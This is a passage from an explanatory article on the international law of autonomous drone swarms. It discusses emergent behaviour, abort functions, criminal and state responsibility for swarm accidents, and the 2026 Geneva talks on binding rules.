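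Engineers call group behaviour "emergent" when nobody programmed it into any single member, as with the shapes that flocking birds form. Verbruggen reports that engineers can check that each drone meets its specification, but that this doesn't validate the group's behaviour. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review whether new weapons are lawful, and a review of one drone could miss what forty do together. Some researchers she cites think it may be difficult even to abort a mission once an emergent swarm misbehaves.

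Her warning applies much more to swarms whose members only react to their neighbours than to those that bid for tasks. In an auction, the scores and messages determine the assignment, even if no one could have predicted which messages would arrive. She also found in 2019 that most swarm tests took place in simulations or controlled laboratories, without the disturbances that cause much of the unpredictability. The field has moved on since, but the Pentagon trial with the pickups suggests that surprises still come from the setting as much as from the algorithm.

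Swarms also leave more weapons on the ground. A commander who sends many cheap drones to overwhelm air defences expects to lose some. If defenders bring down a quarter of 40 drones, ten warheads may lie unexploded among homes and fields. Verbruggen considers this a threat to the principle of distinction. Because the commander expects these losses, the attack plan should account for the harm the warheads are expected to cause.

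Swarms may sometimes make compliance easier, because a drone that can circle has more time to abort than a falling bomb. Pilots sometimes steer a bomb away from its target after release, which they call shifting cold, but the bomb still lands somewhere. Nasu points out that a drone could return to circling, and asks whether designers should make it do so when its camera picture doesn't match the approved target or when unexpected civilians appear. He doesn't think a weapon is unlawful merely because nobody can call it off. But if a reliable abort function is technically feasible, it becomes harder to defend leaving it out as unavoidable.

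### What prosecutors and victims would have to prove

A lawful attack can kill civilians, so identifying who decided on an attack doesn't establish that anyone broke the law. In SIPRI's *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Bo, Bruun and Boulanin examine the two main legal frameworks, state responsibility and individual criminal responsibility. They note that the policy debate had paid little attention to how people would be held responsible in practice.

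| Legal route | Who answers | What someone has to prove | Difficulty with a swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual war crime | Whoever launched, planned or approved the attack | An intentional attack on civilians, or knowledge that it would cause clearly excessive harm | The accused may not have known which target a drone would attack |
| Command responsibility | A superior | A subordinate's crime, effective control over the subordinate, actual or expected knowledge, and a failure to prevent or punish | A drone can't commit a crime |
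| Joint criminal enterprise | Members of a group | A common criminal plan, a contribution to it and the required intent | The common plan is usually a lawful attack |
| State responsibility | The state | Conduct by its forces that breached a duty | Outsiders may not know which precautions were feasible |

War crimes by individuals are defined narrowly. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, a disproportionate attack is a crime only if the person who launched it knew that the harm would be clearly excessive. For results the accused didn't aim at, the court's judges have required something close to certainty that they would follow, so carelessness isn't enough. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took a somewhat broader approach, holding that wilful attacks on civilians could include reckless ones. The commander in the truck example would probably not be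 guilty under either approach, unless there was evidence that they expected people to gather there.

If each target has an independent 12% chance of being struck twice by mistake, a commander who attacks 50 targets can be 99.8% sure that it will happen to at least one, but can't know which. No international court appears to have decided whether such near-certainty counts as knowledge that the unidentified duplicate strike would be excessive. A prosecutor's case would be stronger if the commander had ignored repeated warnings about duplicate strikes in the same town.

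Command responsibility lets courts convict superiors for crimes their subordinates commit, but a drone can't form the intent that a crime requires. The doctrine would cover a commander who knew that an operator was approving attacks on civilians and did nothing, but not one whose swarm misidentified a van, if no person under that commander committed a crime. The Oxford Political Review article is right that the doctrine fits autonomous weapons badly, but a commander who personally launched the swarm can be charged directly for that act.

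Judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal developed the doctrine of joint criminal enterprise for crimes that many people commit together. It requires a common plan to commit a crime, or one that involves a crime, and a significant contribution from the accused. An extended form covers crimes outside the plan if they were a foreseeable result and the accused willingly took that risk. The International Criminal Court uses different rules for people who act together. Under these rules, a planner, an operator and an engineer who prepare a lawful attack are not criminals merely because it goes wrong. If they agreed to target every adult man in a town, the division of work between them and the drones would not protect any of them from liability.

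State responsibility doesn't usually depend on anyone's state of mind. A state answers for what its armed forces do, even when they exceed their orders, and Article 91 of the protocol makes it liable to pay compensation if the case demands it. Launching a swarm is an act of those forces, so the state can't attribute the deaths to its software. The victim's side still has to show a breach, such as a missing weapons review, a known fault that nobody fixed or a feasible check that planners left out. The logs described earlier could help, but the attacking state holds most of them. Few courts can hear such a claim without that state's consent.

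For most accidents involving swarms, state responsibility therefore looks more promising than prosecution. It provides compensation for harm without requiring that an individual be found guilty, but it does less to deter the individual planner, who may never learn that the state paid.

### The 2026 talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed these questions since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The convention's expert group has adopted guiding principles that require humans to retain responsibility for decisions to use force, according to the Raoul Wallenberg Institute's *Accountability for Autonomous Lethality*. The principles don't specify which humans should hold that responsibility.

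On 5 September 2026, the group agreed by consensus on a non-binding text that could lead to rules, according to *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The text was not yet public when the first reports appeared, according to Watson's *Uno erzielt Fortschritt bei Einschränkung von «Killer-Robotern»* (2026), so early accounts came from governments and campaigners who had followed the talks.

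According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the text from the UN talks affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, and it includes restrictions on weapons that can't comply. But late changes, which Russia, the United States and others insisted on, removed references to design and development and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. They also narrowed the scope from all international law to humanitarian law. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, so it has reason to stress these losses. Reuters separately reported that the United States wanted flexibility on human judgment, and that the United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to binding rules.

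The deletions matter more for swarms than they might for a single missile. The score function and the rules for taking over targets are design choices, and emergent behaviour makes a swarm less predictable. Without traceability, investigators may be unable to tell a lost message from a software fault. Existing law still requires states to review weapons and take precautions, but the September text gives them less reason to be specific about design, predictability or traceability.

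Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, asked the review conference in November to open negotiations on a binding instrument, according to the Associated Press report *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, published by WFTV. Around 100 countries supported adopting binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so one country can block a proposal.

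The conference settled on "develop" because some delegations wouldn't accept "negotiate", its president said in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The expert group now has two years and may recommend whether the result should become a binding protocol. A month earlier, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee, where a majority is enough, according to Anews.

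The ICRC wants binding international rules that ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restrict all others. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the ICRC and SIPRI, recommends combining limits on the weapon itself, such as its targets and how long it operates, with limits on where people use it and human supervision with a chance to intervene.

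The ICRC's proposed ban would probably not cover a swarm that bids for armoured vehicles on an operator's list, inside a fixed area far from civilians, but it would rule out one that targets soldiers by their appearance. A swarm with a simple, published score formula is harder to classify if its network may break at any moment. Each drone is predictable, but which one attacks, when, and whether a second follows depend on messages the enemy can block. Negotiators would have to decide whether "unpredictable" in the ban refers to the single drone, the group or the harm the group may do.
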